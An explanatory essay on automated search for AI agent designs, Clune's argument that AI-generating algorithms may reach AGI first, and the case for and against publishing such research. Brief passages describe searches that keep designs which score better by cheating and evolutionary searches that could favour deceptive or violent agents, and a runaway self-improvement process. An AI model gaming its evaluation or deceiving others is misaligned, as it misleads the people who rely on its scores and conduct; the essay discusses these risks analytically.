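# Automated search for agent designs: whether it could bring artificial general intelligence sooner, and how researchers have weighed publishing it

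## Background: AI agents, the search for their designs, and research that is risky to publish

An AI agent is a program that calls a large AI model repeatedly, with tools, memory and a workflow, to carry out a task in several steps. People design most agents by hand. In an automated search, an algorithm proposes designs, scores them, and uses the scores to propose better ones. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, argued in 2019 that algorithms that learn how to produce AI, which he called AI-generating algorithms, may reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before manual design does. AGI means AI that roughly matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. If Clune is right, anyone who invents a good search method has to decide whom to share it with.

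### From a model to an agent

A foundation model, such as GPT or Claude, is a large model that is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, store what it has learned. In the simplest use, a person sends the model one piece of text and gets one back.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses a school arithmetic problem like this one as its worked example. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she earn a day? The answer is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars. In a single call, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. If it leaves out the eggs used for baking, it answers 26, and there is no further step to catch the mistake.

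A short program around the same model can make a small agent. The program calls the model five times with the instruction to reason step by step, which yields five drafts. It sends each draft back with an instruction to look for mistakes and correct them. A few lines of ordinary code then extract the final number from each corrected draft and return the most common one. If four corrected drafts end in 18 and one in 26, the program returns 18. This process uses ten model calls instead of one.

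The vote helps because sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. Wang and colleagues tested voting without any criticism. With 40 drafts per question, Google's PaLM-540B, a 2022 model, went from 56.5% to 74.4% on a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems. The scores themselves are now only of historical interest, but the whole gain came from how the researchers used the model, since they had not retrained it.

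In the egg agent, the model is the weights, and the design is everything else: the two instructions, the number of drafts, the order of the steps, the rule for finding the final number, and the vote. Replacing GPT with Claude would leave the design unchanged, while going from five drafts to forty would change only the design. In general, an agent design is everything in an agent except the model's weights: prompts (the instructions), tools, memory, workflow, and the code that joins them. Much of the literature calls this a "harness" or "scaffold". Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe an agent as a model paired with a harness, and give the harness six jobs. It controls what the model observes, what text the model receives at each call, when the next call happens, which actions are possible, what gets stored, and how the result is checked.

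Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "agent", as Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) note in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. Their own definition is close to the one given at the start. Guo and colleagues also require an agent to act on an environment and change course in response to what it observes there. The egg agent barely meets that standard, since it reacts only to its own criticism. A coding agent meets it more fully, because it reads the files of a software project, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

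### The three parts of a search

The agent could write more or fewer than five drafts, criticise them after the vote instead of before it, or use a calculator. A person can try these variants one at a time or write a program to try them. Hu and colleagues describe every such program as having three parts.

The search space is the set of designs that the search can express. PromptBreeder, an earlier system, changes only the wording of an agent's prompts. On the egg problem, it could keep rewording the two instructions but never add a calculator, because no design in its space contains one. Hu and colleagues let a design be any Python program, so in theory the space includes every possible agent. *ADIAS* (2026), which presents another search method, says that unrestricted code allows better designs, but that useful ones may be extremely rare and a search with a limited budget may not find them.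 Its method therefore uses hints about the task to narrow the search.

The search algorithm is the rule for proposing new designs. In recent work a foundation model usually writes them, after reading earlier designs and their scores. An agent in this role is a meta agent, and the stored collection of earlier designs is the archive. The algorithm has to divide its effort between refining the best design so far and trying odd ones that may lead somewhere later. (In its third round Meta Agent Search, the 2024 experiment by Hu and colleagues, came up with something very like the egg agent: several drafts, a refinement step, and a combination of the best answers.)

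The evaluation function turns a design into a score. Most often the score is the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, the validation set, though it can also take in cost, speed or safety. A current method, *GRAFT* (2026), has the same three parts in compact form. Each candidate S is a Python program, J(S) is its score on the validation set, and P<sub>T</sub> is the group of candidates alive in the last round, T. The search returns

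$$S_{\text{best}} \in \arg\max_{S \in P_T} J(S),$$

which means the candidate with the highest score, or one of them if several tie.

Two weaknesses follow from that line. First, the search ignores any property that J leaves out. If J counts only correct answers, a design that gets one more answer right wins even if it costs a hundred times as much or gets its answers in a way its owner would have forbidden. Second, models give somewhat different outputs each time, so the top score among many candidates is partly due to luck. Careful experimenters therefore test the winner again on questions that were not used in the search.

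### What the search does not include

Searching for agent designs, training a better model, and automating AI research as a whole are different activities that are easy to confuse.

A search for agent designs produces a better program around the same model, without changing the model's weights. The cost is mostly model calls, and Hu and colleagues stress that a person can run such a search with paid access to a company's model over the internet and no expensive hardware. Training a better model changes the weights, and for the strongest models this takes vast amounts of data and computing power. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction between changes to the model and changes to context, tools and architecture. Automating AI research would mean that AI systems choose the questions, write the training code, run the experiments and judge the results. It would include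 both searching for agent designs and training better models.

These activities overlap. Guo and colleagues describe how developers now train into the model's weights some of the planning, tool use and error recovery that the harness used to handle. A system that does AI research is also an agent, so a search could improve its design too. Still, a result about one of these activities is weak evidence about the others. For example, a better harness for mathematics questions doesn't show how fast a laboratory can train its next model.

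### Why better designs might bring AGI closer

Hu and colleagues suggest that a search may be the fastest way to powerful agents and could speed up the arrival of AGI. Their reasoning is roughly that many useful building blocks for agents remain undiscovered, that even the known ones combine in more ways than people have time to try, and that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-made ones in the history of machine learning. In computer vision, for example, researchers once wrote by hand the features that a program should look for in an image, until neural networks learned better features from data. The process could also loop, since the meta agent is itself an agent that a search could improve.

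Better agent designs can bring AGI closer only if an agent's abilities depend substantially on its design, and not almost entirely on its underlying model. The evidence from 2026 is divided on whether they do.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. For example, on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a commercial one, while six leading models in the standard harness scored within 4.9 points of each other. They also cite an automated search that redesigned the harness and raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, another test of long agent tasks.

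Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that almost all such figures come from single runs, although the same agent scores differently when rerun. They tested seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning with nothing changed also altered 13%. On a larger set of tasks, they could show that eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. Some effects were large, but their direction depended on the model. The OpenCode harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a similar result for tasks in AI research and development. Across 36 tasks and three harness settings, each model's best-of-three score moved by no more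 than 0.035.

On the question they asked, Liu and Han have the better evidence, because they measured the noise. But they compared three finished products built by skilled people, and the gap between a crude design and a competent one can be much larger. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. They also didn't set out to test designs from an automated search, so their result leaves open whether a search could find something that human designers have missed. Still, in coding at least, people seem to have found the easy gains already, and a claimed improvement of a few points means little until someone has rerun the old design alongside the new one.

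### Information that carries a risk

Research is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A search for agent designs is dual-use because the person who writes the evaluation function decides what the agents become good at. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined the related term "information hazard" as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

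He classifies such hazards by what is disclosed. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a data hazard. The mere idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb was an idea hazard, because a capable physicist could work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a possibility that was already public. Automated search for agent designs looks mostly like an idea hazard. The framework that Hu and colleagues gave their meta agent is less than 100 lines of code, and a good programmer could probably rebuild such a method from a one- or two-page description, so an author who explains the method but withholds the code withholds rather little.

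The worry about AGI also differs from the usual worry about misuse because it doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. Bostrom calls this a development hazard, in which advancing knowledge increases capabilities and bad consequences follow whether or not any particular enemy exists. In computer security, researchers customarily keep a flaw quiet until the software's owner has had a chance to fix it. If the danger is that AGI arrives too soon, there is no fix to wait for, and delay helps only to the extent that people use the extra time to make AI safer.

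Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of knowledge are so large. Clumsy suppression can draw attention to the secret, and secrecy has often served the people who keep it. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, add practical obstacles to restricting publication. Two harmless papers can combine into something harmful, progress often comes in steps too small to draw a line between, and a rival who ignores an agreement to withhold work gains an advantage. In a companion paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) warn that restriction can leave control over AI with a few wealthy groups and nations. In favour of restriction, they note that delay gives people time to build defences,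 and that it is valuable to have sensible habits in place before more dangerous systems exist.

An author can vary what to release, when, and to whom. The choices that matter most here are these:

- Full release of the paper together with the code, and often the data or the designs that the search found. Other researchers can check the work and build on it, and so can everyone else.
- Release of the paper without the code. Readers get the idea and the results and have to rebuild the rest, which hinders an amateur more than a well-staffed laboratory. Many researchers would see nothing odd in this. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), support for requiring authors to share code, training data or trained models was lower than support for requiring a general description of the method.
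- Staged release, in which the author puts out weaker versions first and stronger ones later, on a timetable or after some outside event. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) discusses it, alongside internal review before publication, as a way to keep the benefits of openness and reduce the risk.
- Silence. Nobody outside can copy the work, and nobody outside can check whether it was as dangerous, or as good, as its authors believed.

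Before researchers decide whether to publish, they decide what to work on. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) points out that disclosure rules are only one tool, and that researchers can also put their effort into the projects most likely to do good.

From 2018 onwards, several research groups had to choose among these options for work they thought might hasten AGI or do harm in other hands. Their cases bear on whether automated search speeds up progress toward AGI, and on who should learn how to do it. The second question depends a good deal on the first. There is little reason, at least on AGI grounds, to hide a method that doesn't speed up progress, and others may soon find one that does.

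## Clune's 2019 argument that search may reach AGI before manual design

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) described two main routes to AGI. On the manual path, people discover the components of intelligence one at a time and later combine them. Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, thought nearly everyone in machine learning was on this path, mostly without saying so. On the other, people write an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), which starts out simple and learns for itself how to produce AGI. Clune had in mind a search over neural networks, the ways they learn and the worlds they learn in. Today's searches for agent designs are a narrower relative of that idea because they don't change the network.

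### The argument and its hedges

Four premises carry the claim that an AI-GA might come first.

1. Learned solutions tend to replace hand-made ones once there is enough data and computing power. In computer vision, his clearest example, programmers first tried to write whole systems themselves. Hand-written features were a halfway stage, because a learning algorithm worked out how to use them. They included HOG, which records the directions of edges in each patch of an image, and SIFT, which describes distinctive points so that a program can find them again in another picture. Neural networks began to displace them around 2012. Clune expected learning to take over the design of the networks next, and he pointed to neural architecture search (NAS), in which an algorithm proposes and tests ways of wiring up a network. When he wrote, a network from such a search held the record on ImageNet,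 an image-recognition benchmark that human designers had worked on intensively.
2. An unintelligent process can produce intelligence. Darwinian evolution began with simple replicators and eventually produced the human mind, so Clune calls learning as much as possible the only approach that people can be certain is able to work.
3. The manual path has a second phase, which researchers rarely mention. Clune lists nearly sixty candidate components, from convolution to theory of mind, and suspects that many more are missing. Someone would have to combine dozens or hundreds of them, although a component that works well beside some of the others may work badly beside the rest. Notable attempts up to then had combined about six to thirteen. Clune thought the full job might occupy a very large team for years or decades, like the Apollo programme, whereas a small team could start on an AI-GA straight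 away.
4. Search makes better use of growing compute. An AI-GA needs an extraordinary amount, but it can also absorb whatever becomes available. Clune cites Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, for the observation that simple methods that exploit massive computing power tend to win in the long run.

Evolution shows at most that an AI-GA is possible. The claim that search may reach AGI sooner rests on the difficulty of combining components by hand and on search's use of compute, and the historical trend supports both points.

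Clune believed, with "high uncertainty", that an AI-GA was more likely than the manual path to produce AGI first. Elsewhere he called the two roughly equally promising. He expected manual systems to perform better and be more useful in the near to middle term, as hand-made features did in computer vision before 2012. His largest doubt was that the manual path, which uses compute more efficiently, might succeed before computers become powerful enough for an AI-GA. He wrote that his confidence would rise greatly if vastly more compute appeared overnight.

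Clune's funding recommendation rests on a weaker claim than his forecast. He argued that even a 1% to 5% chance of an AI-GA reaching AGI first would justify a corresponding share of research money, provided that the benefits of reaching AGI sooner outweigh the risks. He thought they did, though he also considered this route more dangerous than manual design.

### Three pillars, and POET as an example

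An AI-GA has to learn three things, which Clune calls pillars, that researchers normally decide themselves. The first is the network's architecture, which NAS searches for. The second is the learning algorithm, the rule by which experience changes what the network does. In one form of this research, an outer training process uses many related tasks to find starting weights from which the network can learn a new task quickly. The third is the learning environment, which consists of the tasks, the simulated worlds, the rewards, and the order in which the learner meets them. Clune considered environments the hardest and least studied pillar, and in 2019 he knew of no work that tried to combine all three.

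Clune thinks that generating environments by rewarding those that make learners more intelligent would fail, even if people agreed on how to measure intelligence. He borrows an example from his collaborators Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. Nobody could breed bacteria into people by selecting for IQ scores, because every bacterium would score zero and the breeder would have no basis for choosing among them. Rewarding higher scores can also lead the search away from the best solution. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. Clune therefore prefers open-ended search, which keeps producing new problems and solutions without aiming at any one of them. He expects AGI to eventually be one of those solutions.

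The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), which Rui Wang, Clune and colleagues built at Uber, does this on a small scale with a simulated two-legged robot. A short list of numbers, θ<sub>E</sub>, specifies how hilly each obstacle course is, how wide its gaps are and how tall its tree stumps are. Another list, θ<sub>A</sub>, holds the weights of the neural network that controls a robot.

POET begins with one easy course and one untrained network that controls a robot, and trains the network until it does well enough. It then copies the course and changes the copy slightly, say by adding a small gap. A copy of the network starts training on the new course while the original continues on the old one. From then on, POET keeps making new courses from any course on which a network is doing well. It tries existing networks on each new course, and discards the course if it is too easy or if all of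 them do very badly on it. Otherwise, a copy of the best network starts training on the new course.

Robots can also move between existing courses, and this turned out to be essential. *Getting AI to create itself* (Heaven, 2021) describes robots that learned to cross flat ground in a half-kneeling shuffle, dragging one knee, and never learned to stand up there because the shuffle was good enough. Rougher courses forced them to find other ways of moving, and when they returned to flat ground they used both legs. Few human trainers would think to teach a robot to walk on flat ground by first training it to cross ravines.

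POET can only vary its list of numbers for hills, gaps and stumps, so it can't produce a door, a lake or a game of chess. Clune's group next tried Generative Teaching Networks, neural networks that produce training data for other networks and could in principle produce any environment. In an early test, a student network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster from generated images than from real ones, even though many of the generated images hardly looked like digits. Clune concedes that if a generator can produce anything, there may be too much to search through.

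### Neural architecture search against human designers and blind luck

NAS is a good test of whether learned designs will keep replacing hand-made ones, because it automates work that machine-learning researchers were doing themselves. Heaven reports that in 2018 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used NAS to find an image-recognition network that beat the best human designs of the time. Google's later EfficientNets, also a product of NAS, reached high accuracy while being smaller and faster.

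Researchers then checked how much of this success came from the search algorithms. The simplest alternative is random search, which tests randomly chosen designs and keeps the best. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) ran it with early stopping, which abandons unpromising designs before they finish training. It did at least as well as ENAS, a leading NAS method, on both benchmarks, one of small images and one of English text. A variant that shared weights among candidates set a new record for NAS on the text benchmark. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) notes that many NAS papers omitted this comparison.

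How well random search does depends on the search space. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of a thousand papers, points out that the best of k random designs will on average be in the top 100/k per cent of the space. With 200 tests, that is the top half per cent. When experts have filled the space with sensible designs, those in the top half per cent are excellent, and a clever algorithm can improve on them only slightly. The survey also cites work in which random search does badly in large spaces.

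Random search can miss the best design even in a modest search space. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that, on a benchmark called NASBench-101, the best of 2,000 randomly chosen networks reached 93.66% accuracy on average, against 94.18% for a perfect choice. The gap is about half a point, or twice the standard deviation between runs. Later work hasn't established that more sophisticated methods do better. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) compares random search with an evolutionary algorithm on six tasks, and each did better on three. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that random search often matches or beats structured methods given the same compute.

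Random search is still automated search, so its success doesn't support designing networks by hand. But it does shift much of the credit from the search algorithm to the search space, which people designed. Real told Heaven that the earlier Google systems only rearranged proven pieces, so "we could expect a good answer". His team's next system, AutoML-Zero, had to work with basic mathematical operations. It built a neural network by itself and rediscovered gradient descent, the standard method for training one. As of 2021, it had not produced anything to rival human designs.

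Researchers at Google designed the transformer, the most consequential architecture of the period, by hand in 2017, and GPT and its competitors are based on it. Attention, its central mechanism, is on Clune's list of components that an AI-GA could learn. So far, learning has replaced people at finding features and helped them arrange known parts, but there is little evidence that it invents better parts.

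Clune could answer that he predicted a manual lead in the near term, and that hand-made vision features also looked secure until shortly before they became obsolete. That's fair, but it also means that the record of NAS can't do much to confirm his forecast. The comparison with random search matters for agent designs too, because a search algorithm deserves credit only for what it finds beyond random sampling from the same space with the same compute.

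### What evolution proves, and who picks the environments

The human mind shows that evolution can produce general intelligence, but it provides little evidence of how often evolution does so or how many attempts a computer would need. Even if evolution produced a human-like mind on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered how it arose would be living on that planet.

It is also unknown how much computation an AI-GA would need. Clune calls the computation behind natural evolution "unfathomable" and gives no figure. He predicts that researchers will find shortcuts that save orders of magnitude, and his forecast depends heavily on how many. At an illustrative growth rate of tenfold every two years, an AI-GA that needs a thousand times more compute than is affordable today would become affordable in six years, and one that needs ten billion times more would become affordable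 in twenty. The manual path could easily reach AGI within those twenty years.

In a March 2023 interview on the podcast TalkRL, Clune stressed that evolution is very different from random search. Mutations may be random, but evolution keeps what works and builds on it. Someone who drew whole genomes at random would never get even a creature that can copy itself. This is a good reason not to extend the results about random search in neural architecture search (NAS) to open-ended search. Random sampling works well in a small space full of good designs, but it finds almost nothing in the space of all possible organisms or programs.

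Clune hopes to save the most computation by choosing environments well, but a sceptic could object that this is as hard as building AGI. A task generator has to distinguish instructive tasks from merely difficult ones, and judging what is worth learning is a large part of general intelligence. Clune admits that he doesn't know how to reward the generator. His most promising idea is to reward it for a new task if agents trained on earlier tasks learn the task faster than agents that start from scratch, which rules out arbitrary puzzles. The trained agents must also still be able to learn something from the task, so trivial and impossible tasks earn no reward.

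This avoids having to define intelligence, but endless variations on an obstacle course could satisfy both conditions without producing anything close to AGI. When the TalkRL host asked how anyone would know that an open-ended system was making progress, Clune said that people would have to look at it and judge. If an AI-GA needs people to judge what is interesting, it hasn't automated the part that he considers hardest.

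However, the sceptic can't claim that this judgement is strictly necessary, because evolution produced human intelligence without any sense of what was worth learning. Evolution made up for this with computation, so the objection comes back to how much computation the search would need.

### Whether large language models belong to the manual path

Large language models, which are foundation models trained mainly on text, are the strongest evidence against the premise about combining components. Their developers trained one architecture to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then trained it further on more specific goals, rather than assembling hundreds of separate modules. Clune lists planning, causal reasoning and theory of mind separately, but language models show at least some of each although nobody built a module for it. The organisational obstacle has also shrunk, since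 the leading laboratories now assign large teams to a single flagship model.

The premise about compute is also weaker now, for a similar reason. Language models make very good use of growing compute, so this is no longer a special advantage of AI-GAs. Search over architectures is even at a disadvantage, because it must divide a budget that could train one large network among many candidates, such as a hundred networks a hundredth of the size. Clune agreed in the 2023 interview that nobody could afford a search in which every candidate was a full GPT training run. He proposed experimenting with small networks, extrapolating from the results and trying only a few designs at full size, which is also how human researchers work. Searches for agent designs mostly avoid this problem, since each candidate uses a model that someone has already trained.

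In 2019, Clune acknowledged that the manual path might replace many parts with a few simple principles, as physicists have often done with large bodies of theory. He replied that a system that learned everything from a few basic principles would look more like an AI-GA than an engineered assembly of parts. Because the AI-GA approach is the search for such principles, he wrote, "true unification would validate it".

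Language models fit that description in one respect, because most of their abilities come from training rather than programming. But Clune defined an AI-GA as a system that learns its architecture, its learning algorithm and its environments, whereas people chose the transformer, the training method and most of the data for language models. If systems with many parts count for the manual path and systems with few parts count for AI-GAs, regardless of who designed them, a success of manual design could later be counted as evidence for AI-GAs. Testing the forecast therefore requires deciding beforehand which systems count for which path. Clune himself expected hybrids and thought it would often be hard to say which path a project belonged to.

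In 2023 Clune took a stricter position than in his reply. He told TalkRL that GPT was "an amazing meta-learner" but that "GPT alone will not be enough". For example, no text contains a cure for cancer, so a system would have to run experiments and learn from them. By then he had added a fourth pillar, training on human data, and he thought that putting GPT inside an AI-GA might bring success decades earlier. The abstract of a talk, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, likewise says that pre-training will probably be essential. The 2019 essay had already suggested giving the environment generator access to the internet, but only as an aid.

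This sensible revision changes the claim. The original AI-GA was meant to bootstrap itself from scratch, competing with manual design. The revised one starts from GPT, so it depends on manual design having already made much of the progress toward AGI.

### The claim in 2026

Clune now states his forecast more firmly. In a post on X in May 2026, he announced a company, Recursive Superintelligence, that aims to build AI that runs experiments on how to improve itself. Referring to his 2019 essay, he wrote that this "will likely be the fastest path". The company's announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, omits "likely" and gives the goal as superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as two names for the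 same thing and calls its arrival inevitable.

In an interview for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Clune estimated the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He compared its present state to image generation a decade ago, when the pictures were poor, and said a few years of refinement had made them startlingly good. He thinks solutions exist for all the remaining obstacles and only need more work.

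Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, disagreed in the same article. He said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI isn't good enough at judging its own results. If it can't judge whether a change is an improvement, the loop may stop after the first round. This is close to the old objection about environments, and Clune's image analogy doesn't resolve it, because anyone can see at a glance whether a picture looks real, but testing whether a new training method is better may take a long and expensive experiment.

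Clune now has a financial stake in the forecast, which he didn't have in 2019. Investors have put $650 million into the company, and Schlak found its founders guarded about exactly how they are proceeding. The stake doesn't make Clune wrong, but support for the stronger wording has to come from published experiments by him and others, most of which came after 2023.

### How much sooner? An illustration

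Suppose Clune is right that search has some chance of reaching AGI before manual design. The following numbers illustrate how much earlier AGI might then be expected, but they are not a forecast.

Treat each path as a random wait with a constant chance of success per unit of time, known as an exponential waiting time, and assume that neither path affects the other. The manual path alone takes 20 years on average, so its rate is m = 1/20 per year. Search has rate s. The chance that search arrives first is p = s/(m + s), and the expected wait for whichever comes first is

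$$\frac{1}{m+s} = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{m}{m+s} = 20\,(1-p).$$

The expected wait is 19 years at p = 5% and 13.3 years at p = one third. With a constant chance of success, the manual path always has an average of 20 years left, however long people have been working on it. Search therefore saves an average of 20 years when it arrives first, which happens with probability p.

That is also the formula's weak point, because real research accumulates. If the manual path gets closer to AGI every year, a search that beats it after 15 years may save only two or three. Clune's forecast for self-improving AI also has a chance of success that rises over time. He gives 10% within two years and 50% within five, which implies a yearly chance nearly four times as high in the last three years as in the first two.

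The gain shrinks further because both paths need chips, electricity and reliable ways of testing what a system can do. Suppose that meeting these shared needs takes 15 of the 20 years on average, and that search can shorten only the remaining five years that manual design would take. The expected wait is then 15 + 5(1 − p) years.

| Chance that search arrives first | Average wait for search alone, if independent | Expected wait for AGI, if independent | Expected wait for AGI, with a shared 15-year hurdle |
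| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,980 years | 19.8 years | 19.95 years |
| 5% | 380 years | 19 years | 19.75 years |
| One third | 40 years | 13.3 years | 18.3 years |
| One half | 20 years | 10 years | 17.5 years |

With the shared hurdle, a one-in-three chance of arriving first saves less than two years instead of nearly seven.

Clune expected AI-GA research to produce many techniques that the manual path could use, and in 2023 he expected GPT to speed up AI-GAs. Some of this is already routine. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, but that attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads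 the non-profit Future of Life Institute, says in the same article that the companies are now much closer to such leaps.

Even a small effect on manual research can matter more than the chance that the search reaches AGI first. In the independent case with p = 5%, the expected wait falls from 19 years to about 17.4 if by-products of the search make manual research 10% faster. But Clune also wanted the field to move people and money from the manual path to AI-GAs. If that made manual research 10% slower and the search had no useful by-products, the expected wait would be 21 years, longer than with no search at all.

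## Why Clune published the argument, and the case for and against the research

Clune thought that search might reach AGI first, and also that it was the more dangerous route. Near the end of his 2019 essay, he asks why he should write a paper that tells people about this path and urges more of them to take it. He answers in a single paragraph, discussing only the dangers specific to AI-GAs and leaving aside whether anyone should build AGI at all.

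### The dangers he names

Clune's largest worry is that an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in intelligence superior to our own. That process might also start without warning. More computing power makes a system that learns only to recognise images better at that task, but an AI-GA may do little of interest, however long it runs, until someone adds a missing key ingredient. The same computing power may then be enough to set off an open-ended process, and the scientist responsible might find out only afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first, but he didn't rule out a jump that nobody foresaw.

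Clune wrote that on the manual path, no amount of computing power spent on recognising images, playing Go or generating text would suddenly produce a sentient machine. The text example now looks weaker. Whether language models feel anything is an open question, but training on text gave them many abilities that nobody had programmed. Surprises can therefore happen on the manual path too, even if they are more likely with an AI-GA.

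People also have less control over the values of an AI produced by a search than over those of a machine they build piece by piece. Clune imagines a search that copies the struggle for survival, in which agents that deceive or attack their rivals may do better. If they do, the search will favour deceit and violence, whether or not its designer wanted them. If brutal competition is the quickest way to a working AI-GA, or if people believe it is, somebody will have a reason to use it.

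Automated search would probably produce a very large black box, whereas people on the manual path would at least know why they had included each module. Clune doesn't put much weight on this point, because neural networks were already so hard to understand that a more obscure one might make no practical difference.

His last concern is that the agents themselves might suffer. He sees no good reason to think that sufficiently complex artificial agents will never feel pain or pleasure. Evolution produced human intelligence through an immense amount of animal suffering, and a search modelled on it might create and discard vast numbers of agents that suffer too. Clune asks whether people should ban such algorithms but leaves the question open. Unlike the other dangers, this suffering could occur even if the search never reached AGI.

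These dangers don't all apply equally to searches for agent designs. A person can read the prompts and code that such a search produces, although the model inside the agent remains a black box. Much of what the agent values comes from the model's training, which the search doesn't change. But as in Clune's example, the search keeps a design that scores better by cheating. The risk of a sudden jump is harder to assess. Every candidate starts with a capable model, so the missing ingredient, if there is one, could be small.

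### His reasons for publishing

Clune gives three reasons for publishing. He believes that technological advances do more good than harm, though he concedes that this one could be an exception. He thinks society is better off knowing about the path to AGI and its risks, because people can then prepare. And he finds it hard to imagine that society would ignore the fastest path, so he thinks people should start organising to reduce the danger.

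He adds that very intelligent people disagreed with his decision to publish. He respected their opinions, discussed it with them at length, and did not find the choice easy. He does not name them or give their arguments. Still, their dissent deserves some weight, because any one person can release an idea and nobody can take it back, so the most optimistic member of a group tends to decide for everyone (the unilateralist's curse).

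### Whether technology's good record covers this case

The record of past technologies is a fair starting point for judging a new one when people know little else about it. But it is a poor guide to an invention that could cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to record that outcome.

If the manual path would eventually reach AGI, most of AGI's benefits would come either way. The additional danger of an AI-GA should therefore be weighed only against the years it saves, the techniques it yields along the way, and whatever people learn about intelligence from its unfamiliar products.

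Whether it is worth reaching AGI sooner by a more dangerous route depends on how many deaths AGI would prevent and how much risk the route would add. As a rough calculation, suppose AGI prevented one in ten of the about 60 million deaths each year, so that each year of earlier arrival saved 6 million lives. Suppose also that the more dangerous route raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, an expected loss of 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. AGI would have to arrive about 13 years sooner to make up for that loss, and even sooner if future generations count. If AGI prevented half of all deaths, less than three years would be enough. Someone who expects AGI to bring large benefits and the route to add little risk can reasonably agree with Clune, but the general record of technology doesn't establish the size of either.

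Clune also defends AI-GA research by arguing that it would bring benefits long before AGI, and even if it never led to AGI. Algorithms that find good architectures or training tasks are useful in themselves, and the image-recognition networks that Google found by search support this claim. This is a good argument for narrow applications, but it does little to justify the attempt to produce AGI, where most of the danger lies.

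### Inevitable, but how soon?

Clune wrote that he struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity had not invented soon after it became able to. But abandoned technologies are harder to remember because they leave no product behind. There are also examples of restraint. Scientists have cloned sheep and monkeys, but nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned person. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point to precautions that scientists have applied to geoengineering and to gain-of-function research, which can involve making viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

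People have a much stronger incentive to build AGI than to clone a person, however. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion in today's money. With that much at stake, Clune is probably right that someone would pursue whichever path looked fastest.

But if publication brings AGI forward, safety researchers have less time to work before it arrives, even if AGI was certain to arrive eventually. Publication avoids this harm only if AGI would have come just as soon without it.

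The simple model from the previous section can show the difference. The manual path alone takes 20 years on average, so its rate is m = 1/20 per year, and p is the chance that a search starting today reaches AGI first. Suppose that publishing the idea starts the search at once, whereas silence delays it by d years, until somebody else publishes. Publishing then brings AGI forward by an average of

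$$\frac{p}{m}\left(1-e^{-md}\right)\ \text{years}.$$

| Delay before someone else would publish | AGI comes sooner by, if p = 5% | AGI comes sooner by, if p = one third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 1 month | 8 months |
| 10 years | 5 months | 2.6 years |
| Nobody else ever would | 1 year | 6.7 years |

The claim of inevitability rules out only the last row. The harm depends on d, which Clune does not estimate. He says that very few scientists were working on AI-GAs and that he knew of no attempt to combine the three pillars, which suggests a long delay. He also wanted more money for the field to "catalyze its progress", which makes sense only if the pace of research depends on what people read and fund. If he thought his essay would speed up the work, he can't easily also claim that the work would have gone just as fast without it.

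One reply is that d was short because the idea was already circulating. Stanley, Lehman and a colleague had presented open-ended search to machine-learning researchers as a grand challenge in 2017, and interest in learned architectures and learning algorithms was growing quickly. Clune's essay may have done little more than name the idea and outline how to pursue it. I find this the most persuasive argument for inevitability, though it can also be used against that view.

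 If someone else would have published within a year or two, Clune's essay gave the public only a year or two of extra warning.

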